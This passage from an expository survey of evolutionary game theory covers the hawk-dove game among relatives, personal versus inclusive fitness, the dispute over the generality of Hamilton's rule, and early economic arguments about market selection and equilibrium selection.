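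Critics also object that the mechanisms overlap. Offspring settle next to their parents in the network model and stay in their parents' group in the group model, so cooperators tend to interact with relatives in both. West and colleagues class limited dispersal, like kin recognition, as a source of indirect benefits. They criticise an earlier classification for treating a spatial model by Nowak and Robert May as a case of mutual benefit, because they think the model relies on kin selection. Nowak acknowledged that one could compare the mechanisms using the broader mathematical theory of kin selection, but chose not to.

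The list also omits benefits that arise as a by-product of self-interest, and sanctions like those that peas impose. A rival classification by Laurent Lehmann and Laurent Keller, summarised in *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, covers both in its four categories: by-product benefits, reciprocity, kin selection, and manipulation through enforcement or deception. Nowak considered punishment but doubted that it was a separate mechanism, because the existing models of it also relied on reputation, groups or networks.

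*Human cooperation* (2013), a later review that Nowak co-wrote, keeps the five mechanisms and defines a mechanism as a structure of interaction, such as repeated meetings or a network of neighbours. By that definition, networks and families can be separate mechanisms even if cooperation spreads in both because relatives interact with each other. The list therefore describes the circumstances in which cooperation evolves, but does not show that it evolves for five independent reasons.

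## The hawk-dove game between relatives

Many animals compete mainly with relatives. Nestlings struggle over food with their siblings, and young that settle near home meet their cousins. Hawks should be rarer in these contests, because a hawk that injures a relative may be harming copies of its own genes. Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, describes Maynard Smith's 1978 proposal for calculating how much rarer, which was to add the relative's payoff, multiplied by relatedness r, to one's own and then find the ESS of the game with these new payoffs. Hamilton had used the same shortcut in 1971.

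### Pure hawks and doves

With V = 2, C = 4 and r = 1/4, as for half-siblings, Maynard Smith's proposal gives the following payoffs to the player on the left:

| | Opponent is a hawk | Opponent is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 − 0.25 = −1.25 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Dove | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |

If a fraction h of the population are hawks, a hawk gets 2 − 3.25h and a dove 1.25 − 0.75h. The two are equal when h is 3/10, compared with 1/2 among strangers.

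Alan Grafen showed in 1979 that this answer is wrong for a population of pure hawks and pure doves. The new payoffs include the effect on a relative, but the calculation still assumes that opponents meet at random. Relatives are in fact more likely than strangers to have the same strategy. When 3/10 of the population are hawks, the half-sibling of a hawk is a hawk with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/10, or 0.475, while the half-sibling of a dove is a hawk with probability 0.225. Hawks have an actual payoff of 0.575 and doves 0.775, so hawks become rarer.

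The correct calculation uses the original payoffs and the true chances of meeting each type. A hawk meets another hawk with probability r + (1 − r)h, and a dove meets one with probability (1 − r)h. The average payoff of hawks minus that of doves is therefore

(1 − r)(V − hC)/2 − rC/2.

The first term is the hawks' advantage among strangers, scaled down because only a fraction 1 − r of opponents are effectively random. The second is the hawks' disadvantage against their own type, since two hawks earn C/2 less each than two doves. The total is zero when

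h = V/C − r/(1 − r).

For half-siblings, h is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. A hawk then meets another hawk in 3/8 of its contests and earns an average of −3/8 + 2 × 5/8, or 7/8. A dove meets a hawk in 1/8 of its contests and earns 1 in the rest, so it also averages 7/8. Hawks disappear once r reaches V/(V + C), which is 1/3 in this example, so full siblings should all be doves.

### Animals that mix

The answer changes if animals inherit a probability of escalating. Suppose nearly everyone escalates with probability y, and a rare mutant with probability x. A mutant earns π(x, y) = 1 + x − y − 2xy against an ordinary opponent. A fraction r of its opponents carry the same mutation, so its average payoff is

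rπ(x, x) + (1 − r)π(x, y).

If y is stable, a slight change in x away from y must bring no gain. The slope of the mutant's payoff at x = y is (1 − r) − 2(1 + r)y, which is zero when y = (1 − r)/[2(1 + r)]. For any V and C, with C greater than V, the result is

y = (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r).

For half-siblings this is 0.3, as Maynard Smith's method predicts. Larger changes do not help a mutant either. In a population that escalates with probability 0.3, a mutant that escalates with probability x earns 0.82 − 0.5(x − 0.3)², which is highest when x is 0.3. Grafen found that in this case the inclusive fitness approach "amazingly happens to give the correct answer".

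The table compares the two results for V = 2 and C = 4.

| Relatedness | Share of hawks, pure types | Probability of escalating, mixers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/8 | 36% | 39% |
| 1/4 | 17% | 30% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 17% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Among strangers, pure types and mixers can coexist because they earn the same, but among relatives mixers have an advantage. In the stable population of half-siblings with one sixth hawks, every hawk and dove earns 0.875. A rare mutant that escalates half the time earns 0.5 against its own kind and about 1.17 against the rest of the population, averaging 1. By the same calculation, a mutant with any other probability of escalating strictly between 0 and 1 also earns more than 0.875. The lower figure of one sixth hawks therefore holds only if animals cannot inherit a mixed strategy.

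### Negative synergy

The two answers differ because the effects of each animal's behaviour do not simply add up. Let p be 1 for a dove and 0 for a hawk, and let q describe its opponent in the same way. The payoff is then

w = −1 + p + 3q − 2pq.

Two hawks get −1 each. If one of them becomes a dove, it gains 1 by avoiding injury and its opponent gains 3. If these effects added up, two doves would get 3 each, but they get only 1 each, so the synergy is −2. The synergy is negative because giving way saves an animal from injury only if its opponent is a hawk. Against a dove, an animal that gives way loses half the prize.

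Queller's rule, which adds a synergy term to Hamilton's, gives the right answer for pure types. With b = 3, c = −1 and d = −2, doves do better when

3r − 2[r + (1 − r)D] > −1,

where D is their share of the population. For half-siblings this holds as long as D is below 5/6, which again leaves 1/6 for hawks. Without the synergy term, the condition would be 3r > −1, and doves would take over even among strangers. *Kin selection and frequency dependence* (Queller, 1984) treats synergy as separate from kin selection, because it can arise whether or not the players are related.

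### Personal and inclusive fitness

W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted Grafen's argument in 1979 and gave the name personal fitness to the payoff it uses. For an animal that plays x against a relative that plays y, the two measures are:

- personal fitness: rπ(x, x) + (1 − r)π(x, y)
- inclusive fitness: π(x, y) + rπ(y, x)

Personal fitness includes the effects of relatives' behaviour on an individual, while inclusive fitness includes the effects of the individual's behaviour on its relatives. Hines and Maynard Smith imagined clones, each with its own strategy. An individual plays a member of its own clone with probability r and a random opponent otherwise.

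This version of inclusive fitness adds the relative's whole payoff, whereas Hamilton's 1964 definition counted only the part that the individual caused. In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) show that the difference does not matter when payoffs are additive. When payoffs are not additive, it is unclear how much of an animal's payoff its partner caused, so Hamilton's definition is hard to apply.

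Bergstrom expresses each measure as a maxim. For personal fitness, the maxim is to act in your own interest, but as if your relative would copy you with probability r. For inclusive fitness, it is to value your relative's fitness r times as much as your own. In *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*, Bergstrom (1993) shortens the second maxim for full siblings to "Love thy sibling half as well as thyself". He calls the first "semi-Kantian", because with r = 1 it resembles Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only as you could want everyone to act. The semi-Kantian maxim is also the basis of *Homo moralis*, a later economic model of moral preferences.

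Both measures count the change in one's own payoff and r times a change in the relative's. They differ in what they assume the relative is doing. Inclusive fitness assumes that it behaves normally, while personal fitness assumes that it has made the same change. The advantage of playing x in a population that plays y is therefore larger in personal than in inclusive fitness by

r[π(x, x) + π(y, y) − π(x, y) − π(y, x)].

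In the donation game, the benefit of help does not depend on what the recipient does, so the expression in brackets is zero and the two measures agree. In the hawk-dove game, the expression is −2(x − y)². It equals −2 for a switch from dove to hawk, but −0.0002 for a change of 0.01 in the probability of escalating. Inclusive fitness therefore gives the right answer for mixers, who can change by small steps, but the wrong one for pure types.

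Inclusive fitness calculations can also wrongly predict that a new strategy will fail. Bergstrom's example is a stag hunt between full siblings. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, as before, but a hare is worth only 1. In a population of hare hunters, a rare stag hunter has a one-half chance of having a sibling who also hunts stag. It earns 2 on average, compared with 1 for a hare hunter, so stag hunting spreads. But the inclusive fitness payoffs are 1.5 for hunting hare and 0.5 for hunting stag, which wrongly implies that stag hunting cannot spread. The bracketed expression is positive here because siblings do better by making the same choice.

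When hares are worth 3, a similar problem arises with mixed strategies. If every sibling hunts stag half the time, each earns 2.5, but a rare mutant that always hunts stag or always hunts hare earns 3. The mixture is therefore unstable, even though it appears to be an equilibrium because all strategies have equal inclusive fitness. Relatedness thus favours pure types in the stag hunt, whereas it favours mixers in the hawk-dove game.

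Bergstrom proves that, for behaviours whose value varies smoothly, the first test is the same under both measures, namely that a very small change brings no gain. A behaviour that passes this test can still be a best response under one measure and a worst response under the other. *Unifying genetic and game theoretic models of kin selection for continuous traits* (1998) shows that this kind of reasoning can fail for continuous traits even when selection is weak.

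Okasha and Martens's conclusion for biologists in the field is that a behaviour may be at an evolutionary equilibrium even if it does not maximise inclusive fitness in this sense. In their model with synergy, however, animals behave as if they were maximising personal fitness. They caution that this result may not extend to more complicated populations. The result also assumes that r stays constant as behaviour evolves.

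### Siblings with two parents

Grafen's calculation treats animals as clones, but most siblings inherit genes from two parents. Bergstrom modelled such families with a single gene that controls how siblings treat each other. Suppose almost everyone carries two copies of the normal version, and a mutation appears that is dominant, meaning that a single copy affects behaviour. While the mutation is rare, nearly every carrier has one parent with it and one without, so a carrier's full sibling also has it with probability 1/2. The mutant's average payoff is then its personal fitness with r = 1/2.

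If siblings have the same mother but share a father only with probability s, the result depends on which parent passed on the mutation. A sibling also carries the mutation with probability 1/2 if the mother passed it on and s/2 if the father did. The average is 1/4 + s/4, the usual value of r.

Recessive mutations, by contrast, affect behaviour only in animals with two copies. Such animals first appear when two carriers mate, and their siblings may carry one copy but behave normally. Bergstrom counted the copies of the gene in families where it affects behaviour. One fifth are in mutants whose sibling is also a mutant, three fifths in mutants whose sibling behaves normally, and one fifth in normally behaving carriers whose sibling is a mutant.

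In a population of doves with a payoff of 1 each, a dominant gene for playing hawk against full siblings has a payoff of 0.5 when V = 2 and C = 4, so it cannot spread. A recessive gene has a payoff of −1/5 + 2 × 3/5 + 0, or exactly 1. If the loss from injury, C, is 3 instead of 4, the dominant gene's payoff is still only 0.75, but the recessive gene's is 1.1, so the recessive gene spreads. The prediction that full siblings will all be doves therefore depends on how the behaviour is inherited.

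It also depends on siblings being unable to tell who is older. Suppose a dominant mutation makes its carriers hawks when they are the older sibling and doves when they are the younger. With C = 4 again, older carriers get 2. Younger carriers get 0 if their older sibling also has the mutation and 1 if not. Carriers average 1.25, so the mutation can invade a population of doves. Birth order then settles contests, as ownership does under the Bourgeois strategy.

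Bergstrom found that when siblings have different roles, the right measure is the semi-Kantian payoff if one gene controls behaviour in both roles, and inclusive fitness if separate, independently inherited genes control each role. In the stag hunt with hares worth 1, if one gene controls both roles, a single mutation can make both siblings hunt stag, and it spreads because they sometimes succeed together. If the genes are separate, a mutation that affects only older siblings leaves them hunting stag alone, because their younger siblings still chase hares even if they carry it.

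### Contests between relatives

Most family contests allow for more than two levels of aggression. In one of Bergstrom's examples, a litter competes for its mother's milk, and each animal's share depends on how hard it struggles compared with the others. Suppose two animals divide milk worth 1 unit of fitness in proportion to their efforts, and each unit of effort reduces an animal's own fitness by 1. The stable effort is then (1 − r)/4. Two unrelated animals would each lose a quarter of the milk's value to the struggle, and full siblings would each lose an eighth. Personal and inclusive fitness give the same result here because effort can change gradually and each additional unit secures less milk than the one before.

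Plants may compete with relatives too, for example by growing taller than their neighbours. In *A Generalization of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle for Dynamic Evolutionary Games among Relatives*, Day and Taylor (2000) revisited a 1978 model of how competing plants should divide their resources between growth and seeds over a season. The model was based on inclusive fitness, without a check of the genetics. They showed that this method was not valid in general but had happened to give the right result.

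Animals may also watch each other's fights. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, added eavesdroppers to the hawk-dove game. An eavesdropper plays hawk if its opponent lost its last contest and dove if its opponent won. With V = 2 and C = 4, their formulas predict that eavesdroppers make up 40 per cent of the population if opponents are unrelated and 77 per cent if they are half-siblings. In both cases, the share of hawks is the same as it would be without eavesdroppers. Eavesdroppers make up almost the whole population when r is close to 1/3, and disappear when r exceeds about 0.61.

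Eavesdropping is useless at high relatedness, because nearly all opponents have the same strategy and their past results reveal little about what they will do next. Individuals still usually escalate more often than they would without eavesdroppers, since winning one fight makes an eavesdropper back down in the next. If animals inherit only a probability of becoming eavesdroppers, eavesdroppers never take over completely. An experiment showed that green swordtail fish eavesdrop on fights, and Baker and colleagues suggest repeating it with groups of fish that differ in relatedness.

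In *Strangers and brothers*, Ensminger and Crowley (2007) modelled a game of this kind between two male house mice, related or unrelated, competing for females. They took the model's values from laboratory data on males of equal size.

### Neighbours on a grid

When relatives settle near one another, doves may meet mostly their neighbours. In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that this can harm doves, although one might expect it to help them. They used the snowdrift game, which Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, treat as the hawk-dove game with cooperators in place of doves.

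The website EvoLudo has interactive versions of such models, in which each individual occupies one site on a grid and plays only its neighbours. Neighbours with higher payoffs can then replace it with their own offspring. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma survive in compact clusters, but doves in the hawk-dove game form thin, branching ones and are less common than they would be with random encounters. If the prize is large enough relative to the harm from injury, the doves die out.

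The running example shows how this happens. Suppose each animal has four neighbours and adds up its payoffs from all of them. Along a straight border, a dove has three dove neighbours and one hawk, and earns 3. A hawk on the other side has three hawk neighbours and one dove, and earns −1, so doves advance. They advance unevenly, which makes the border ragged. A hawk with doves on three sides earns 5, while a neighbouring dove that faces no other hawk earns 3, so hawks spread there. Doves can survive in small groups or even alone, because a dove surrounded by hawks earns 0 and avoids the injuries that hawks inflict on one another.

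According to EvoLudo, this result holds for grids of different shapes, whether sites change together or one at a time. When players inherit a probability of cooperating, EvoLudo reports that space also makes them less cooperative if all sites change together.

Grafen's formula, by contrast, predicts fewer hawks whenever like types meet more often. One reason for the difference is that doves meet each other much less in thin clusters than they would in compact ones. Another is that animals on the grid compete for space with the same neighbours they play against, so a dove that gives way helps a rival for its own site. In Grafen's model, relatives fight each other but compete with the whole population for places in the next generation. Baker and colleagues make the same assumption and suggest that it applies to nestmates, which interact before they disperse and compete for mates or territories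 elsewhere.

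## How general Hamilton's rule is

Biologists have made opposite claims about how often Hamilton's rule is true. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that it "almost never holds". A reply from 137 biologists, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (2011), describes inclusive fitness as being as general as the genetic theory of natural selection. Both claims are defensible because they are about different versions of the rule. The version that almost never holds uses values of b and c fixed in advance, while the general version gets them by fitting a line to the very change that the rule is supposed to explain.

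### Two definitions of b and c

In Hamilton's 1964 theory, b is what the recipient of help gains and c is what the helper loses, compared with what would have happened without the help. In 1992, David Queller proposed defining them instead by fitting a linear function to the whole population, which predicts an individual's number of offspring from its own strategy and its partner's. The cost c is then the fitted loss from being a cooperator, and the benefit b is the fitted gain from having a cooperator as a partner.

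The two definitions agree if the effects of help add up, but not if there is synergy. In the earlier example of half-siblings (r = 1/4) with b = 3, c = 1 and synergy of 0.5, cooperation spreads only once more than a third of the population cooperates. If b and c keep their original values, rb is 0.75, less than c, so the rule predicts that cooperation will always decline, which is wrong when more than a third of the population cooperates.

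The regression has no term for synergy, so it spreads the extra payoff d over b and c. Let m be the chance that a cooperator's partner also cooperates, which is r + (1 − r)p when a fraction p of the population cooperates. Cooperators get dm from synergy on average, and defectors get nothing. To match this difference, the fit lowers the cost and raises the benefit by the same amount, s. The lower cost makes cooperators better off by s. The higher benefit gives them a further advantage of rs, because their partners are more likely to cooperate. The two must add up to dm, so

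s = dm/(1 + r).

| Share of cooperators | Fitted cost | Fitted benefit | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 3.13 | −0.09 |
| 33⅓% | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 3.37 | 0.21 |

The sign of rb − c is now correct in every row, but the animals behave the same way throughout and only the make-up of the population changes. Different partners would also change the numbers. For example, among strangers, with 10 per cent cooperators, the fitted cost is 0.95.

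An experiment would not find the fitted cost either. If 10 per cent of the half-siblings cooperate and we stop one cooperator from helping, it saves only 0.84 on average, because it sometimes loses the synergy. If we make a defector help, it loses 0.96 on average. The fitted cost, 0.87, is between the two. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* explored whether R. A. Fisher's "average effect" of substituting one version of a gene for another gives the fitted cost a causal meaning.

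*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) cites work showing that Fisher's average effect does correspond to a well-defined intervention, and argues that dividing up change in this way can support claims about what would have happened otherwise. Even if this is right, the effect in the example would depend on how common cooperators are.

### The dispute since 2010

According to Birch and Okasha (2015), the 137 biologists accused Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence. Queller was among them, although he had devised the version of the rule with a separate term for synergy.

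The two sides were partly arguing about different versions of Hamilton's rule. Allen and colleagues (2013) explain that the 2010 article examined the approach limited to additive effects. They add that experiments on cooperating microbes have found non-additive effects. Andy Gardner, Stuart West and Geoff Wild defended the rule in *The genetical theory of kin selection* (2011) and denied that it needed restrictive assumptions. They meant the regression version, which follows from the Price equation whether or not effects are additive.

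*The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions* (Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues, 2017) accepts that this version is always true but argues that b and c cannot predict the change in the trait because they depend on it. The regression requires every individual's strategy and number of offspring, and anyone who knows these can work out the change directly.

The Broad Institute talk abstract *Hamilton's rule makes no prediction and cannot be tested empirically* adds that the general rule is not specific to biology, since it holds for the regression slopes in any suitable data set. It would hold for house prices, for example. Let c be the fitted loss in price from having a garden, b the fitted gain from having a neighbour with one, and r the slope when neighbours' gardens are regressed on one's own. Houses with gardens then cost more on average exactly when rb is greater than c.

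The philosopher Jonathan Birch agrees with much of this. In *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), he compares the general rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. A breakdown of the result by state does not predict or cause the national result, but can still be informative.

For Birch, the rule's value lies in sorting explanations. If a trait is spreading, there are four possibilities:

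- It is costly to its carriers but benefits their relatives, as when a squirrel with pups of her own adopts a related orphan.
- It benefits its carriers directly, as reciprocal help can.
- It does both.
- Something other than fitness differences between individuals is at least partly responsible, such as chance, migration or mutation.

If a trait spreads even though it lowers its carriers' lifetime reproduction, biologists know to look for either benefits to relatives or a cause other than selection. If they attribute the spread to benefits to relatives, they must also explain what brings the relatives together.

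The labels can mislead. Allen and colleagues imagined a "hanger-on" trait that makes its carriers seek out companions with high fitness but does not affect anyone's reproduction. The companions of hangers-on have more offspring than average, so the regression gives the trait a positive b. Birch points out that rb equals c in this example, so the rule correctly implies that selection is not spreading the trait, but he accepts that b and c do not always measure a trait's effects. The scheme is a useful checklist, but we cannot tell from the fitted numbers alone which explanation is true.

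### Small differences between strategies

A third version of Hamilton's rule lies between the original and the regression version. Boyd (2019), summarizing Birch and Okasha's review, describes it as an approximation that is often useful for predicting how traits evolve. It assumes weak selection, in the sense that a mutant behaves only slightly differently from everyone else. Under this assumption, synergy still affects b and c, but almost all of its effect can be divided between them.

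Suppose the half-siblings in the example inherit a probability of cooperating, and everyone cooperates 30 per cent of the time. An additional act of help costs 1 but brings an expected 0.15 from synergy, so its net cost is 0.85. The partner gains 3.15. Multiplied by the relatedness of a quarter, this gain is about 0.79, which is less than the net cost. Hamilton's rule therefore correctly implies that a mutant that cooperates 31 per cent of the time does slightly worse than the others. The calculation omits only the occasions on which the mutant and a partner with the same mutation both help because of the mutation, which are too rare to matter when the difference is one percentage point.

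If the mutant always cooperates, the same calculation predicts that it will earn about 0.04 less than the others, but it actually earns about 0.02 more. Weak selection therefore makes the rule reliable for small steps, even in a population where synergy gives a large step the opposite result.

Critics see the assumption of weak selection as an arbitrary way of saving the theory. Birch replies that Hamilton had independent reasons for it, because he followed Fisher in thinking that complex adaptations arise from many small changes. Fisher compared a mutation to a random turn of the knob on a microscope that is nearly in focus. A tiny turn has an even chance of improving the picture, while a large one will probably overshoot.

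Birch acknowledges that later work complicated this argument. Motoo Kimura pointed out that mutations with small effects are more likely to disappear by chance, and H. Allen Orr showed that the first steps towards an optimum are often large. The approximation is therefore easier to defend when an existing behaviour is being refined than when a new one originates. It also fails for Grafen's pure hawks and doves, which differ as much as two strategies can.

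Birch argues that inclusive fitness provides a single standard of improvement during gradual evolution, while an animal's own number of offspring does not. Suppose selection first improves how well an animal feeds itself, then makes it more generous to relatives, and finally reduces how much reproduction it gives up by helping them. Its inclusive fitness rises at every stage, but its own reproduction, excluding the effects of any help it receives, falls at the second.

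In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) expect the differences between strategies to be small in most populations that biologists study, because selection has already brought them close to equilibrium. They also object that Nowak and colleagues confused the general regression version of the rule with the simpler one that fieldworkers use. The objection is fair against anyone who takes the 2017 argument as a reason to abandon the simpler rule. But Nowak and colleagues' stated conclusion concerns only the general version, and Levin and Grafen accept that its b and c are hard to interpret and measure.

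### One rule for each model

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has long criticised the way biologists use the Price equation. He now accepts that the regression version of Hamilton's rule is always correct, but shows that countless other rules are too.

The errors from a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the variables in the model. If those variables include an individual's own strategy, the fitted numbers of offspring have the same covariance with strategy as the real numbers. By the Price equation, that covariance determines how selection changes the population. The fitted numbers therefore give this change exactly, even if the model is a poor description of how the strategy affects fitness.

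Van Veelen showed this with 27,500 simulated parents whose expected number of offspring rose with the square of a trait. A straight-line fit estimated a linear effect of 0.984, although the true linear effect was zero. The equation still reproduced the change in the population exactly. When van Veelen added a squared term, the fit estimated a linear effect of 0.04 and a squared effect of 0.944, close to the true values of 0 and 1. Including the squared term did little harm when it was unnecessary. In data with no squared effect, the fit estimated one of only −0.016.

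The general version of Hamilton's rule has a separate benefit for each way in which the two partners' strategies affect fitness, and a separate measure of relatedness for each benefit:

r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + … > c.

Each relatedness is the slope of a regression on the individual's own strategy. For an ordinary benefit, the regression predicts the partner's strategy, and the slope is the usual r. For synergy, it predicts the product of the two strategies, and the slope is m, which gives Queller's rule. Queller's rule reduces to Hamilton's when synergy is zero. If the trait also has no effect on partners, Hamilton's rule reduces to 0 > c, so the trait spreads if it benefits its carriers.

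Even that simplest rule correctly predicts the direction of selection on social behaviour if c comes from a regression. Among full siblings in the donation game, cooperators earn 0.5 more than defectors, so the fitted cost is −0.5. The rule correctly implies that cooperation will spread, but it makes helping look beneficial to the helper, when each helper loses 1 by helping and gains more from its siblings' help. Biologists use Hamilton's rule here because it separates the cost of helping from the benefit of being helped. Van Veelen argues that, for the same reason, they should include synergy when it exists.

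In the half-sibling example, this means using b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.5 at every frequency. Only m changes as cooperation spreads. A biologist who estimated these three numbers when 10 per cent of the population cooperated could correctly predict from them that cooperation would increase at 90 per cent. The values of b and c fitted to Hamilton's rule at 10 per cent, 3.13 and 0.87, would wrongly predict a decline.

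The same approach works for traits that affect nobody else. Suppose animals with one copy of a gene have more offspring than animals with two copies or none, which do equally well. The gene then spreads until it makes up half of all copies in the population, and declines if it starts above half. A straight-line fit gives the right direction of change on either side of one half, but its slope changes sign, while a model with a squared term has the same coefficients at every frequency.

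In sexual species, payoffs and relatedness may not be enough to predict whether cooperation is stable. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* reports that cooperation takes over in the donation game whenever Hamilton's original condition holds, regardless of how genes determine behaviour. In other prisoner's dilemmas, changing how genes determine behaviour can make a cooperative population unstable, even when the payoffs stay the same and relatedness is still one half.

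### The reviewers' objections

*eLife* published the reviews of van Veelen's article along with his replies. One reviewer rejected the whole project, arguing that Hamilton's rule is already exact and needs no improvement. Van Veelen answered that the existing rule is general because it holds for every population, whereas the new version is general because it allows every model of fitness. A second reviewer agreed that the original manuscript had made this distinction clear. The reviewer who had rejected the project did not comment on the revision.

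François Rousset had made a stronger objection in 2015, arguing that leaving out synergy does not make the regression wrong, because its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the variables in it. Van Veelen replied that least squares guarantees these properties for any model, so by that standard no model could be wrong, including one that treats helping siblings as affecting only the helper. The errors are correlated with the missing variable, in this case whether both partners cooperate. This seems decisive against the claim that the regression describes the behaviour correctly, though the rule remains true about the direction of change.

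The second reviewer also doubted that real populations have a "true" mathematical model, and wanted a clearer distinction between describing data and drawing inferences from them. Van Veelen responded that statisticians always reason about an unknown process behind the data, and that uncertainty about the process means uncertainty about which rule to use. A theorist who writes down a model does not have this uncertainty, and so has no justification for fitting a different one.

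Another reviewer, who largely agreed with van Veelen, thought that biologists would struggle to estimate so many extra terms, since they can rarely estimate even r, b and c. Van Veelen had no easy remedy. A small sample may be too noisy to reveal real synergy, and statistics can then do little to help biologists choose between rules.

*The science of sacrifice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) quotes van Veelen as saying that the result closes the debate. Benjamin Allen, who co-wrote the critiques of 2013 and 2017, is more cautious in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025). He welcomes the new framework because its numbers describe the behaviour more fully. For example, a curve can show that offspring do best with a moderate amount of help, which a straight line would hide. But he notes that the method still starts from a known change and does not predict it. This is true of the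 generation that supplies the data. Predicting another generation requires assuming that the estimated effects will stay the same, which is more plausible if the model includes the synergy.

### Tests and choices of method

Van Veelen also concludes that biologists should stop testing whether Hamilton's rule holds, because the regression version cannot fail, and should instead find out how a behaviour affects fitness. On this view, all 12 field studies in Bourke's survey addressed the wrong question. Van Veelen had already argued in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) that such studies test neither version of the rule. In these studies, researchers usually choose a behaviour that is already present, assume that selection favours it, and check whether their estimate of rb exceeds c.

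This criticism is right about what the studies can prove, but it undervalues their ability to reveal mistakes. The squirrel researchers estimated b and c from the survival of pups, not from a change in gene frequencies, so their calculation could have given the wrong sign. A wrong sign would have shown a mistake in the estimates, in the assumption that effects are additive, or in the belief that selection favours adoption. Van Veelen accepts that the problem largely does not affect comparisons that test whether cooperation increases with relatedness.

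The mathematics is no longer in serious dispute. With fixed costs and benefits, Hamilton's rule is exact when effects are additive and approximate when differences in behaviour are small, and the regression version always gives the right direction of selection. Both sides agree that kin selection occurs but disagree about how to divide up evolutionary change, and the best way depends on the purpose. Birch mentions multilevel selection, which separates selection within groups from selection between them, as a rival scheme. Price's version of it requires a population with distinct groups, whereas Hamilton's rule does not.

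A theorist who has put synergy into a model has little reason to use a rule that hides it, but a fieldworker usually has less information. Levin and Grafen point out that an observer can see which animals help but not which ones carry genes for helping. Suppose animals that helped a full sibling raise 4 young on average, recipients of help raise 8, and the rest raise 5. Helpers have the fewest young, but some recipients carry the same genes and had no chance to help. To compare offspring numbers directly, the observer would have to know which recipients those are. To apply Hamilton's rule, the observer needs only c = 1, b = 3 and r = 1/2, provided that the three groups are otherwise alike and the effects of help roughly add up.

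## Learning and equilibrium selection in economics

Economists used selection arguments before biologists had a theory of games. In 1950 Armen Alchian observed that managers who cannot foresee the future cannot know which decision will maximise profit. He argued that the market still selects profitable firms, whatever their managers intended, because firms that make losses disappear. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, since a firm that falls far short will not stay in business. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, rank Alchian's article among the most important contributions to economics.

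The argument from market selection has two weaknesses. Competition can select only among the firms that exist, so the survivors may be far from the best possible. A firm's profits also depend on what its rivals do, and neither Alchian nor Friedman modeled this.

Alchian's idea led to evolutionary economics, which studies how firms and institutions change. Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, distinguish this field from attempts to explain human beings by natural selection. The economists Gary Becker and Jack Hirshleifer made such attempts after E. O. Wilson published *Sociobiology* in 1975.

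### Becker's altruist

Becker had already shown how one generous person can restrain a selfish one. If a child hurts a sibling, a parent who cares about both will shift money to the victim, so the "rotten kid" ends up worse off. The economist David Friedman points out in *The Economics of Altruism* that the parent only needs to know how happy the two children are and doesn't have to see one hurt the other.

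In 1976 Becker extended the argument to people who are not related. Collins (2011), in *Rotten kids and altruism*, repeats an example in which an egoist can gain $800 by an act that costs an altruist $5,000. Suppose the altruist has $50,000, the egoist has $10,000, and the altruist always gives enough to make them equal. If the egoist refrains from the act, each ends up with $30,000. If the egoist goes ahead, they have $55,800 between them and each ends up with $27,900. The egoist therefore refrains, so the altruist's generosity prevents a loss to both.

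The restraint depends on the size of the gift. An egoist who receives $100 a year from the altruist can lose at most $100 by misbehaving, and gifts will usually be small if one altruist has to share them among many people. Collins and colleagues also object that the model explains why selection might not eliminate altruism, but not how it could have spread in the first place.

Hirshleifer (1977), in *Economics from a Biological Viewpoint*, made a similar complaint. According to Collins (2013), he objected that Becker simply assumed some level of altruism, when the point of turning to biology was to find out what people's tastes would be. Robson (2001) also notes that Becker treated economics as more basic than biology. Hirshleifer wanted economists to investigate where preferences come from, and models of inherited preferences later did so. Most economists who adopted evolutionary game theory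 were concerned with a different problem, which came from game theory itself.

### Too many equilibria

Game theory was a standard tool in economics by the 1980s, but it assumed that people choose what is best for them and correctly predict what others will do. Mailath (1998) calls these two assumptions "heroic" in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*. In the stag hunt, two rational hunters with different expectations may choose differently, leaving one with nothing.

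The theory of markets makes similar assumptions, but the equilibria of a competitive economy usually share important properties, such as efficiency. The equilibria of a game can be very different, so it matters which one people reach.

Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that the hunters cannot always coordinate on stag by talking first. Suppose hares are easier to catch when the other hunter is busy with a stag, so that a lone hare hunter gets 3.5 instead of 3. Each hunter then gains if the other hunts stag, whatever he plans to hunt himself. Both will therefore promise to hunt stag, and neither learns anything from the other's promise.

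Theorists also tried to eliminate equilibria by assuming more rationality. One method is backward induction, which works out the last move first. Consider a game in which the first player can either end the game by taking $10 and leaving the second player nothing, or pass. The second player can then take $100 and leave $9, or pass. The first can then take $1,000 and leave $99, or pass again, which ends the game with $999 for the first player and $10,000 for the second.

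At the last move, the first player prefers $1,000 to $999. The second player foresees this and takes $100 rather than wait for $99. The first player foresees that and takes $10 rather than $9. So two rational players stop immediately, although both could have had far more. Mailath reports that many researchers no longer trust this prediction in longer versions of the game, because even a small chance that the other player will pass can make passing worthwhile.

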